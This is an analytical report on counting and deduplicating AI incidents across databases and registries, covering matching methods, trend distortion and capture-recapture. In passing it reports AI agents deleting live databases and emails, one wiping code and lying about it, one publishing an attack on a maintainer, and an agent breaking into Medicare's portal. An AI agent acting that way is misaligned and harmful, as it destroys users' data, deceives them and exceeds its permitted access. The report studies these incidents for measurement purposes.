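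The AI Incident Database grew from 815 incidents in October 2024 to 1,460 in spring 2026. MIT's AI incident tracker adds no incidents to this total, because it consists of a language model's classifications of reports from that database. Merging the two without noticing the overlap would count every shared incident twice.

### Matching a new report to a known incident

Since 2022, editors at the AI Incident Database have had a tool that finds incidents similar to a new submission. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022), who built it as students at Oregon State University, describe it in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*. The tool converts the submission's text into a vector and compares it with each incident's vector, which is the average of the vectors for that incident's reports. Editors use the most similar incidents to check whether the database already covers the event.

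The students tested the tool by removing one report at a time from the database and checking whether the tool returned the incident it came from, which it did for about 94% of reports. It gave odd results for texts of only a few sentences. Broce and colleagues also suspected that incidents with few reports were less likely to score highly. That would be a weakness, because an incident has few reports when it is new, and an editor who misses it then will create a second record.

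*Automating AI Failure Tracking* tested newer methods on the 815 incidents and 3,805 reports in the October 2024 snapshot. The researchers trained each model on three quarters of the reports and tested it on an eighth of them (475 reports). For each test report, the model ranked all the incidents by how similar their titles and descriptions were to it.

| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
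|---|---|
| Word search | 58.4% |
| Word search with added machine-written queries | 70.4% |
| Best sentence model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best sentence model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

The best model was a small one that converts whole passages into vectors. Its scores imply that it ranked the correct incident first for about 94% or 95% of the 475 test reports. An editor who read its top three suggestions would have missed the correct incident for about nine reports. The length of the description made little difference.

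These figures are probably better than an editor would get in daily work. The average incident in the snapshot had nearly five reports, so for many of the test reports, the training data must have included other reports of the same incident. The researchers also ran a version in which they added training reports in chronological order, as would happen in practice. With all the training reports included, the correct incident was in the top three for 95.3% of test reports. The figure fell from 94.0% to 88.3% at the third of five stages before it recovered, although the researchers describe the improvement over time as consistent.

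A larger problem is that every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the test did not measure whether the model could identify a new one. In the AI Incident Database, roughly one submission in four starts a new record. Because the model ranks existing incidents, it would put one of them first even if none matched. To work without an editor, the software would need a similarity threshold below which it opened a new incident, and the published test does not show where to set it.

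### From 895 posts to 698 incidents

Social media posts have no editor to group them. *Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected posts on X in which users shared evidence of AI systems that seemed to ignore instructions, deceive people or pursue their own goals. A language model scored the posts, and 895 from October 2025 to March 2026 had strong enough evidence to keep. The researchers then removed repeats in three stages.

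| Stage | What the researchers did | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Treated each post as its own group | 895 |
| 1 | Grouped posts with similar summaries | 809 |
| 2 | Joined groups with the same product and type of action within 60 days | 690 |
| 3 | Reviewed the larger groups and corrected mistakes | 698 |

The first stage compared the words in posts using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words, and joined posts whose average similarity was at least 0.45. This groups posts that repeat a story in much the same words, but it doesn't join a post that quotes the original with one that analyses it. The second stage therefore merged groups with a similarity as low as 0.15 if they shared a product and an action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data".

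The final count was 698 incidents from 895 posts, so 197 posts (22%) were repeats. Most of the repeats were about one incident, in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted a user's emails. That incident accounted for 112 posts. Without it, the collection would have 783 posts for 697 incidents, or 1.12 posts per incident instead of 1.28. A single popular story can therefore account for most of the duplication in a collection, even when the typical incident has only one record.

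#### Mistakes that the review found

The third stage covered only groups of three or more posts. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it, so a language model did at least some of the reading.

The reviewers separated six posts about Claude deleting data that the second stage had joined, although each concerned a different user. One user had lost a mobile app's folder, another a database and a third the contents of a Downloads folder. The posts spanned 67 days despite a 60-day limit, because the limit applied to each pair of groups and a chain of pairs could run for longer.

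They also joined two groups of posts about the same event. An OpenClaw agent had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and then published a blog post attacking the maintainer who had rejected it. One group was mostly about the agent's second attempt to submit the code, and the other was about the blog post.

The review introduced mistakes of its own. Another group had five posts about Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software:

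- 21 October: the agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything
- 2 December: a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents
- 21 December: a later report of the database deletion
- 29 December: the agent wiped a user's code during a test and lied about it
- 22 January: a follow-up on the wiped code

By the paper's own descriptions, the five posts cover two incidents and a round-up, but the reviewers split them into five incidents. The total of 698 is therefore at least two too high, or three if the round-up should not count. The effect on the total is tiny, but the mistake shows how correcting a false merge can create missed matches.

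The researchers may also have left a false merge in place. One group they approved contains 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory, spread over 90 days, though their criteria treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of separate incidents. The posts could be retellings of one incident or reports from several users who had the same accident. The researchers did not review merged pairs of posts, and they acknowledge that some may be false merges.

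#### One deletion in two collections

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also includes a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, and dates the event to July 2025. The posts of 21 October and 21 December almost certainly describe this event, so *Scheming in the wild* counts it twice, in a period that began three months after it happened.

The merged collections would initially contain three records of this deletion, dated July, October and December. The July record is at least 82 days older than the October post, and the December post came 61 days after that, so a 60-day window would not directly connect any two of them. A person who saw the records together would easily recognize the match from the descriptions, since few companies lose a live database during a code freeze.

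### A registry with a human check on every link

Kumar and colleagues built their registry of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press. The search produced 602 candidates. Software proposed links between candidates that had similar titles or shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or a company and date. A curator reviewed every proposed link and merged 115 duplicates, or 19% of the candidates, which left 487 records.

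The registry has a written rule for a common situation in security data, where someone reports a weakness in a product and criminals use it months later. Kumar and colleagues give the attack its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about whether harm occurred. They also publish which candidates went into each record and why, so an outsider can undo a merger that seems wrong, which isn't possible in databases that overwrite or delete the original entries.

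A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's decisions, so Kumar and colleagues don't treat the check as independent and report no agreement statistics. The curator's review protects well against false merges, since a person looked at each one, but less well against missed matches, because two candidates with different sources, dates and titles might never have come up as a possible link.

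Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved real harm to someone. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone, rather than incidents in the ordinary sense. Kumar and colleagues also warn that duplicates among the sources do not indicate how many events no source reported.

| Collection | Records before | Records after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about AI scheming | 895 | 698 | 22% |
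| Agent Incident Registry | 602 | 487 | 19% |
| OECD entries on chatbots and self-harm | 85 | 4 | 95%, including composite stories |

The first two shares are close, but this may be a coincidence, since one collection consists of social media posts and the other of material from many kinds of source. The third is much higher because it concerns a subject that newspapers cover repeatedly, in a database that divides coverage every four days. An analyst can't apply any of these percentages to a different database.

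### Merging three databases into 9,001 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, describes the largest merger so far. It combines the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors gather incidents and controversies by hand. The merged data, collected in the first eight days of September, cover 9,001 incidents from January 2016 onwards. Of these, 2,872 come from the two collections with human editors and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor.

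#### Links and screening

The researchers first joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or the web address of an article. A shared address can link records even if two databases give different dates and describe the event in different words. However, it doesn't prove that the records describe the same incident, because the AI Incident Database can attach one report to several incidents, and a round-up article might appear under each incident it mentions.

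Next, a language model screened the OECD entries that no human-edited record covered. It kept an entry only if harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part in it. This removed hazards and stories about ordinary computer failures.

#### A 45-day window

The remaining records went into clusters. Two records could share a cluster if their dates were no more than 45 days apart and their titles and summaries had a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.2. This threshold is low, so unrelated records about similar products would often share a cluster, which was acceptable because the clusters were only lists of candidates for a language model to sort through.

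The window is over ten times as long as the OECD's, but it compares different kinds of dates. The AI Incident Database records the date of the incident, while the OECD records the date of the news report. If an incident happened on 1 March and the first article appeared on 20 April, its two records would be 50 days apart and would not enter the same cluster.

Such delays are common. The researchers later worked out when the harm began for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where they also had the date in the database, it was typically 117 days after the harm began, and at least 485 days after for a quarter of these incidents. These gaps are between an event and its record, not between two records of one event, but they suggest that 45 days is often too short to connect a record dated by the event with one dated by the news.

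#### Verdicts from a language model

For each cluster, the model received a numbered list of titles, dates and summaries and grouped the records into incidents. Its instructions were to join records if they covered the same event, one continuous episode involving the same system and company, or a response such as a lawsuit or an investigation. It had to keep records apart if they covered different events of the same kind, or the same harm caused by different companies.

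Under its instructions, the model had to leave records separate when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". The European Medicines Agency follows the same principle for drug reports. This rule biases the remaining errors towards counting too many incidents, by an amount that depends on how often the model was unsure.

The researchers gave human editors' decisions extra protection. While sorting a cluster, the model could not merge two records from the human-edited collections. The researchers tested those pairs separately if their similarity was at least 0.3, and applied the same test to pairs of groups from different clusters if the clustering might have split one incident. The model rechecked only its "same" answers, which again favours keeping records apart.

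The second test can link late coverage to the original incident. Under the researchers' definition, a lawsuit filed a year after an accident belongs to the same incident, but a 45-day window would rarely put the two stories in one cluster. Only a shared article or the second test could then join them.

#### What the total includes

Some of the 9,001 incidents may be trend stories. The model had to keep round-ups and trend pieces apart from other records so that they would not cause separate incidents to be merged. However, a trend story that described real harm could still pass the screening, match no other record and be counted as its own incident. Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, removed composite stories before counting cases.

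The published data flow starts after the grouping, with 9,001 incidents, so it does not show how many records were merged. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents in spring and presumably more by September, yet only 6,129 of the merged incidents come from it. Unless many of the monitor's entries date from before 2016, at least a third of its incidents either failed the screening or were merged into another record. These figures do not show how many of those were duplicates.

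The paper's accuracy figures also don't show how good the grouping was. A human coder and the main model agreed closely on labels for 100 incidents (kappa = 0.92), such as the type of risk and who had suffered harm. But a model can label an incident correctly even when half of its records are missing or one of them belongs to a different event. To test the grouping, someone would have to read a sample of records the model joined and a sample of similar records it kept apart. The researchers have released their data and instructions, which should make such a test easier.

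Until then, 9,001 is best read as an estimate with an unknown error. The method is more careful than adding up the databases, and under its instructions a missed match is better than a false merge. It is still unknown how many duplicates remain among the 6,129 incidents from the OECD's monitor, where no editor had grouped the articles beforehand.

#### The Medicare breach

These rules would be hard to apply to a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

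A database that records when an incident happened would date the breach to June. One that uses the date of the news would date it to September or later, assuming that no article appeared before the government knew of the breach. The two records would be at least 63 days apart, so a 45-day window would not match them. Articles were still appearing in November, when the subject had become Australia's plans to regulate AI. Under a four-day window, one of those articles could start another entry, which might be as much about the planned rules as about the breach.

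The name of the portal would help match the records, since few other incidents involve Medicare. A link to the same article in both databases would join them whatever their dates. Without such a link, the merger's method would depend on its second comparison, between groups from different clusters, to match the June record with the later ones about the same breach.

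## Calculations of how double counting changes incident counts and trends

Nobody has measured how many duplicates remain in a merged AI incident database, but simple arithmetic shows how much a given number of them would matter:

records = incidents × records per incident

If 20 incidents have an average of 1.6 records each, the database contains 32 records. Counting each record as a separate incident overestimates the number of incidents by 60%.

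Double counting doesn't change the growth rate as long as the average number of records per incident stays the same. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 and the average stays at 1.6 records each, records rise from 32 to 48, and both increases are 50%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than levels, provided that the method of measurement doesn't change. Double counting still inflates the absolute increase, since there are 16 more records but only 10 more incidents.

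### How new laws can create a trend

The number of records per incident will probably change in 2027, because New York and Illinois start requiring reports that January. Suppose 20 incidents occur in 2026 and 20 in 2027. In each year, 8 are reportable only in the EU and 12 under all the laws then in force. Assume also that developers file every required report and that the two Illinois offices keep a joint register.

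| Incidents per year | Records in 2026 | Records in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 reportable only in the EU | 8 | 8 |
| 12 reportable everywhere | 24 (EU, California) | 48 (EU, California, New York, Illinois) |
| All 20 | 32 | 56 |
| Records per incident | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The merged database shows a rise of 75%, although the number of incidents has not changed.

Deduplication reduces the false rise but doesn't remove it. Each year has 20 actual incidents, plus 12 surplus records in 2026 and 36 in 2027. If a program links 80% of the surplus records to the right incident, 2.4 and 7.2 remain, so the counts are 22.4 and 27.2, still a false rise of 21%. To get the false rise below 5%, the program would have to link about 96% of the surplus records.

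This calculation assumes that the program links the same share of surplus records each year, but programs compare pairs of records, and an incident with four records has six pairs. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, a paper on linkage errors in health research, point out that a missed link between two records may do no harm if both link to a third. Suppose the program finds each true pair 80% of the time, independently of the others, and joins all connected records. An incident with two records is then counted 1.2 times on average, and an incident with four is counted 1.04 times. The counts would be 22.4 and 20.4, a false fall of 9%. Misses are unlikely to be independent, since a New York filing with the wrong date may fail to match all three other records. The remaining error could therefore go in either direction.

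Record linkage errors can bias a comparison if they are more common on one side of it. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* describes simulations of infection rates in two children's intensive care units. Random linkage errors had no significant effect on the estimated difference between the units, because they affected both equally. Errors concentrated in one hospital biased the difference by up to 38% when 70% of records had a match, and by up to 53% when 10% did. A comparison of AI incident counts between two years could be biased in the same way if the reporting rules changed between them.

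### What a rising count can mean

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which reported 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. Duplicates could explain the whole increase only if the number of records per incident had grown by a factor of 2.4 in two years. That is unlikely, because the social media posts in *Scheming in the wild* averaged only 1.28 per incident before the researchers removed repeats.

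The rise could still have causes other than more dangerous AI. People may be using AI more, or journalists may be covering it more. In Mengesha and colleagues' study of American chatbot users and self-harm, different measures gave very different trends:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
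| Estimated conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated share of conversations about self-harm that went wrong in this way | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The danger appears to grow rapidly in the raw entries, but the last row suggests that each conversation became safer. The estimates in the last two rows are rough because Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. Their model gives a probability of only 59% that use rose while harm per use fell.

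*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with AI use and finds that incidents declined relative to use. Part of the index consists of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, which may include several complaints about the same event. The paper keeps all of these notices and argues that this makes its estimate of the decline conservative. That is true only if duplicates became a larger share of the notices over the period. If their share was constant, they had no effect on the rate of change in that part of the index, and if it fell, they exaggerated the decline.

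The count for the most recent year is always too low at first because some incidents have not yet been reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how long reports usually take to arrive and raising recent counts accordingly. Duplicates could distort this correction. If a database records a new article about a two-year-old accident as a separate incident, the article looks like a very late first report. This lengthens the estimated delay, so the correction raises recent counts too much.

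### How false merges can hide a real rise

Suppose there are 20 unrelated incidents in 2026. In 2027 there are 20 more unrelated incidents, and a faulty update to one popular agent causes another 20, so the true annual count doubles to 40. The incidents caused by the update involve the same developer, model and type of harm within a few weeks, so a matching program could easily merge them all into one. It would then count 21 incidents in 2027, a rise of 5%. If it merged them in pairs, it would count 30, a rise of 50%.

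The AI Incident Database would also count 21, because it groups variants under the first incident. A hospital regulator counting affected hospitals also needs the other 19.

A record with 20 reports could cover one much-publicised accident or several separate incidents. An analyst can't tell which from the number of reports, and has to check whether they name different victims or places.

### Severe incidents and the mix of harms

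Severe incidents probably leave more records than minor ones. More laws require reporting them, more people have a reason to report them, and they take longer to resolve and get press coverage for longer. In drug safety, Janiczak and colleagues found that 97% of duplicate reports described a serious outcome, compared with 83% of other reports.

Suppose 20 of 100 incidents are severe and have four records each, while the other 80 have an average of 1.2. The database then has 80 records of severe incidents and 96 of minor ones. Severe incidents make up 45% of the records but only 20% of the incidents.

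A change in the mix of incidents can also create a false trend. If 30 of the next year's 100 incidents are severe, the database will have 204 records, up from 176. Incidents appear to rise by 16%, although there are still 100 and each kind produces as many records per incident as before. To rule this out, an analyst has to check records per incident separately for each kind of harm.

Double counting can have little effect on the share of serious incidents if nearly all incidents in a database are serious. In Janiczak and colleagues' sample, 88% of reports described a serious outcome, compared with 85% when each case is counted once. The share from outside the United States fell more, from 55% of reports to about 44% of cases, assuming that the foreign share was the same among sets of duplicates as among the reports in them. A merged AI database could similarly exaggerate the share of incidents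 in places with several reporting laws or a large English-language press.

### Why duplicates make counts look too certain

Even if the risk of an incident stays the same, the number of incidents varies from year to year by chance. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently at a steady rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 60 has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, and falls between 45 and 75 in about 95% of years.

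Records don't behave this way, because several can come from one incident. If the incidents follow a Poisson distribution and each leaves k records, then:

variance of the record count ÷ average record count = average of k² ÷ average of k

Suppose half of incidents leave one record and half leave five. If k is the number of records an incident leaves, the average of k is 3 and the average of k² is (1 + 25) ÷ 2, or 13. The variance of the yearly record count is therefore 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3, times what the simple Poisson model assumes. With an average of 20 incidents and 60 records a year, the standard deviation is about 16, and about 95% of years fall between 28 and 92 records. An analyst who used the narrower Poisson range would treat a year with 85 records as strong evidence of a rise, though chance could easily produce that count.

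The number of incidents would usually fall between 11 and 29, or within 44% of the average. The number of records would actually fall within 53% of its average, but the simple model gives a range of only 25% either side. Under that model, including duplicates makes the total look nearly twice as precise as a count of incidents, even though duplicates add no information about the incident rate.

One famous incident can make the problem much worse. In *Scheming in the wild*, 112 of the 895 posts were about one agent that deleted a user's emails. By the same formula, the variance of the number of posts would be at least 15 times the Poisson figure. This estimate is unstable because it depends almost entirely on one incident, but it shows why a monthly count of posts is a poor measure of how often AI systems misbehave.

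### What separate totals can show

Outside researchers can't link the state offices' reports, but they can use the published totals to estimate a range for the number of distinct incidents. If California publishes a total of *a* incidents and New York a total of *b*, the number of distinct incidents is between the larger of the two totals and *a* + *b*. It equals the lower limit if every incident in the smaller total is also in the larger one, and the upper limit if no incident is in both. For example, totals of 20 and 16 would mean between 20 and 36 distinct incidents. These limits assume that each office has already removed its own duplicates.

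The limits on the trend are much wider. If the next year's totals are 25 and 22, there were between 25 and 47 incidents. The number of incidents could have fallen by as much as 31% (from 36 to 25) or risen by as much as 135% (from 20 to 47), even though both states reported an increase.

An analyst could narrow the range by assuming that at least 80% of the incidents in the smaller total are also in the larger one, since the two states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The ranges would then be 20 to 23 and 25 to 29, and the rise would be between 9% and 45%. This assumption could fail if the two offices reviewed the same incidents in different years. The offices could make the assumption unnecessary by comparing their files and publishing the size of the overlap.

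### Capture-recapture

The size of the overlap, if known, may also help estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If 80% of the second sample have marks, the first catch presumably included about 80% of the fish. Researchers also use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from medical registers.

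Suppose California and New York each receive 20 filings and 16 incidents appear in both. New York's filings suggest that California has heard of 16 in every 20 incidents, or 80%. The estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25. The usual formula gives the same answer:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25

The two states know of 24 incidents between them (20 + 20 − 16), so the estimate implies one that neither has heard of.

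#### Missed matches

The method is very sensitive to linkage errors. If the analyst misses four of the 16 matches, the overlap appears to be 12 and the estimate rises to 33. The missed matches raise both the number of incidents that the states seem to know of, from 24 to 28, and the estimated number of unreported incidents, from one to about five. False matches have the opposite effect. Adding two to the 16 true matches would lower the estimate to 22, fewer than the 24 incidents actually reported.

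The usual margin of error doesn't account for missed matches. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a small-sample version of the formula, which gives nearly the same estimates here. The 95% range is about 24 to 27 with the correct overlap and 28 to 40 with the four missed matches, so the two ranges don't meet.

In a larger example, *Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources for estimating prevalence* compared 138,341 records of drug users in community treatment in England with 41,700 from prisons. Exact matching found 13,731 people in both, and probabilistic matching found 17,544. Multiplying the two record counts and dividing by the overlap would give a total of about 420,000 people with exact matching and 329,000 with probabilistic matching. The exact-matching estimate would therefore include about 91,000 more people, who may not exist.

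*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) describes a way to correct the overlap by having staff carefully recheck a random sample of records. If they recheck 10 of California's 20 filings and find two missed matches, they can assume four in total and raise the overlap from 12 to 16. In simulations with 1,000 people, this removed nearly all the bias, but the standard error was usually two to three times what it would have been with perfect linkage. For a register with 20 filings, it would be easier to recheck them all. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) instead estimates matching accuracy from the number of links each record has, which requires no human review but makes more assumptions.

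#### Why one filer breaks the method

The main problem with using capture-recapture on two official AI registers is that it assumes the lists are independent, so that an incident's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. This assumption would fail even if the records were linked perfectly, because a developer that reports an incident to California will normally report it to New York too, and a developer that fails to notice an incident will report it to neither.

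Suppose 60 incidents occurred, but developers noticed only 25. Each state received reports of 20 of these (80%), and 16 were reported to both. The formula gives 25, the correct number of noticed incidents. The estimate omits the other 35 because the overlap depends only on what happens after a developer decides to file.

Forwarded reports are even worse. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call them "precaptured" in *Recapture or Precapture?*. If New York sends California its reports and California enters them as its own, the overlap grows even though neither state has learned of anything new. Something similar happens with workplace deaths in Norway. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, when the police and labour inspectors know of a death, the doctor who signs the death certificate probably does too.

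A capture-recapture estimate of total incidents is too low if being on one list makes an incident more likely to be on the other, and too high if it makes this less likely. Estimates from EU and Californian records could be too high because some events are reportable in only one of the two places. With 20 EU records, 12 Californian records and an overlap of 4, the formula gives 20 × 12 / 4 = 60 incidents, even if the overlap is small only because the laws cover different events. An analyst should first exclude events that are not reportable in both places.

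It is possible to calculate how much the answer depends on independence. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, use the odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if incidents tend to be on both or neither. For two lists:

unreported incidents = odds ratio × (only on first list × only on second list) ÷ overlap

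In the example, each state has 4 incidents that the other lacks, so the number of unreported incidents is the odds ratio × 4 × 4 ÷ 16, which equals the odds ratio. An analyst who thinks the odds ratio is between 1 and 10 would report a total of 25 to 34. The range would include the true total of 60 only if the analyst allowed for an odds ratio of 36, and nothing in the two lists would suggest one that high.

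Using more lists doesn't necessarily make estimates of the total more reliable. Jones and colleagues used three lists of problem drug users in England, from treatment, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Jones and colleagues recommend recording when each person entered each list and who referred them, so that analysts can remove referred cases from the overlap. AI offices could similarly mark every forwarded report.

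Comparing an official register with a news-based database would be more promising, since journalists sometimes learn of incidents that developers have missed or concealed. The two sources would still not be independent, because severe incidents are more likely to appear in both and developers may file after reading the news. Mengesha and colleagues think that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm. Using today's databases to set lower limits is safer than using them for capture-recapture.

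### Measured effects on drug safety statistics

Drug researchers have occasionally traced a wrong result to duplicate reports. They often use the reporting odds ratio, which compares how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs. A value of 1 means no difference, and a high value can prompt an investigation.

A 2022 analysis of the FDA's database found 16 reports linking the cancer drug niraparib to a rare lung disease, with a reporting odds ratio of 471. Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*, found 14 reports in their own search, and software based on the hit-miss model reduced these to six. Details they obtained from the FDA showed that all six had the same country, treatment dates, medical history and lot number. Three also had the same age, weight and date for the disease,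 which the other three left out. Schilder and colleagues concluded that there had been only one patient. The patient had taken several suspect drugs, and five of the six reports came from other manufacturers.

Schilder and colleagues work for GSK, which sells niraparib and has an interest in clearing the drug, but the identical lot number is strong evidence of duplication. The 2022 analysis removed only reports with the same identification number, so it could not have removed copies that different companies filed under their own numbers.

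Counting one case instead of 16 would lower the reporting odds ratio to about 29, if nothing else in the database changed. That ratio still looks alarming even though it depends on one patient, so an analyst who removed the duplicates but looked only at the ratio could have raised the same false alarm. It is therefore important to also require a minimum number of distinct cases.

Less extreme duplication has smaller effects. Kiguba and colleagues cite the FDA's quinine reports, a fifth of which were duplicates, as an example of an exaggerated warning. They also report that 287 (8%) of 3,572 reports linking the antipsychotic clozapine to inflammation of the heart muscle were duplicates. Removing these would change the reporting odds ratio by about 8% if the reports on other drugs contained no duplicates, and by less if they did.

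Duplicates can also hide a danger. Suppose a side effect appears in 10 of 1,000 reports about one drug and 500 of 100,000 reports about all others, so the reporting odds ratio is about 2. If duplicates add 500 reports of that side effect for the other drugs, the ratio falls to about 1 and the difference disappears. Barrett et al. and Janiczak et al. both warn of this error, but neither measured how often it happens.

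Comparisons between drugs are especially risky because duplication varies so much. In one of the twelve FDA reviews that Janiczak and colleagues examined, none of the 101 reports were duplicates, while in another, 51 of 54 were. The largest set of duplicates in the study had 21 reports, so those 54 reports described between 6 and 28 cases. The first review therefore covered between 3.6 and 17 times as many cases as the second, but raw report counts would suggest only about twice as many. Comparing two AI developers by raw records could be just as misleading if one is much more famous.

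Janiczak and colleagues think that removing duplicates with an imperfect method is probably better than leaving them in. This is likely true of most AI incident counts, but the faulty agent example is an exception, because aggressive deduplication would have hidden the problem a regulator most needed to see.

### What an analyst should publish

Publishing only a deduplicated count hides the judgements used to produce it. Analysts should publish the raw count next to it, with the number of records per incident for each year and, if possible, for each kind of harm. Readers can then see whether a rise in records came from more incidents or from more records per incident.

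The results should also cover several matching thresholds. In the next example, which uses invented error rates, 20 incidents produce 32 records in 2026, and 30 incidents produce 66 records in 2027. Ten of the 2027 incidents are similar and come from a single flaw. The true rise in incidents is 50%.

| Matching threshold | Surplus records linked | Incidents lost to false merges in 2027 | Count in 2026 | Count in 2027 | Rise |
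|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0% | 0 | 32 | 66 | 106% |
| Strict | 60% | 0 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 79% |
| Medium | 80% | 3 | 22.4 | 34.2 | 53% |
| Loose | 95% | 8 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 16% |

The medium threshold comes closest to the truth, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. An analyst with real data would not know which row was best. All four rows show a rise, but its size depends on the threshold. Doidge and Harron note that simple best-case and worst-case calculations like these are often enough to show the plausible range. Any margin of error for chance should be calculated from the number of incidents, not the number of records.

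The analyst should also list when each source began and any later change in its rules or software, so that readers can limit comparisons to sources that operated throughout the period. In the example of the new laws, the EU and California together have 32 records in each year, so leaving out New York and Illinois removes the false 75% rise without any matching of records. The full database is still better for finding incidents, since a new source may include some that the old ones missed.

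## Experience with shared identifiers and single filing points

Matching records after they arrive always leaves some errors. Regulators in other fields have tried to avoid much of this matching, either by giving every report of one event a common number or by asking only one company to report it. Crash reporting for automated cars is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because several companies may have to report the same crash to the US government.

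### Crashes of automated cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), the car's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system and the operator could each have to report the same crash, and each could then send updates. NHTSA therefore warned that the number of reports was "not a meaningful safety metric".

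NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025) describes separate fields for updates and for reports by different companies. An updated report keeps its Report ID and gets a new version number. The Same Incident ID links different companies' reports of the same crash. NHTSA generates this ID from details in the reports, so the companies don't have to agree on a number.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used both fields to reduce filings from 2021 to 2026 to distinct crashes.

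| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Keep the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Remove crashes in parking lots or without the system verifiably engaged | 3,031 |
| Combine reports of the same crash | 2,668 |

Updates made up about 12% of the filings, and repeat reports by other companies made up about 12% of the reports that remained in scope. Counting both as separate crashes would have inflated the crash total by roughly 28%.

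Nearly all of the links between different companies' reports came from the Same Incident ID. Jang found only five pairs it had missed, and in each pair the written descriptions cited the other report's number. Missed pairs without such a reference would be harder to spot, so the true number may be higher. Most of the links appear to come from two partnerships: 149 groups joined reports by Cruise and its owner General Motors, and 139 joined reports by Waymo and its contractor Transdev.

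Cars are an easy case because each has a vehicle identification number and each crash has a place and time. Even so, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a missing or wrong vehicle number may make the Same Incident ID missing or wrong too. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which rebuilt 1,477 crashes from the same source, therefore also compared details such as the time, the vehicles' movements and the injuries. Thousands of copies of an AI model share one name, so the nearest equivalent of a vehicle number might be the account or session in which an agent ran, but the state AI laws don't require developers to report either one.

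In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring a company to report a crash if it learned of the crash only from another company's report and has nothing materially different to add (definition reproduced in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). The agency estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the amended order. Dropping some categories of work saved 5,639 hours, though ending repeat reports was only one of several changes.

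The amendment also makes raw report counts harder to compare over time. The in-scope crashes in Jang's data averaged 1.14 reports each, not counting updates. If that average fell to 1, the same number of crashes would produce 12% fewer reports. The amendment also excluded many minor crashes, which would lower the count further.

### Aviation reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and staff combine reports of the same event into one database record. According to slides from ASRS (2013), 20% of all reports "are matched to unique events", which presumably means one report in five shared an event with another. Human analysts can therefore group reports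 by event on a far larger scale than any AI office is likely to need.

NASA wants several people to report the same event. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection covers only the person named on the report, so a captain can't file on behalf of the first officer. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) quotes NASA's other reason, that multiple reports give "a richer, fuller picture of what happened". The system benefits from several accounts of an event but still has only one record to count.

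NASA removes the identities of people who report and destroys the original reports to protect them. If analysts combine two events by mistake, nobody can consult the originals to separate them. European drug regulators avoid this problem by keeping the original reports that were merged into each master case. AI offices would probably need to keep original reports anyway, as evidence of whether a developer met its legal duties.

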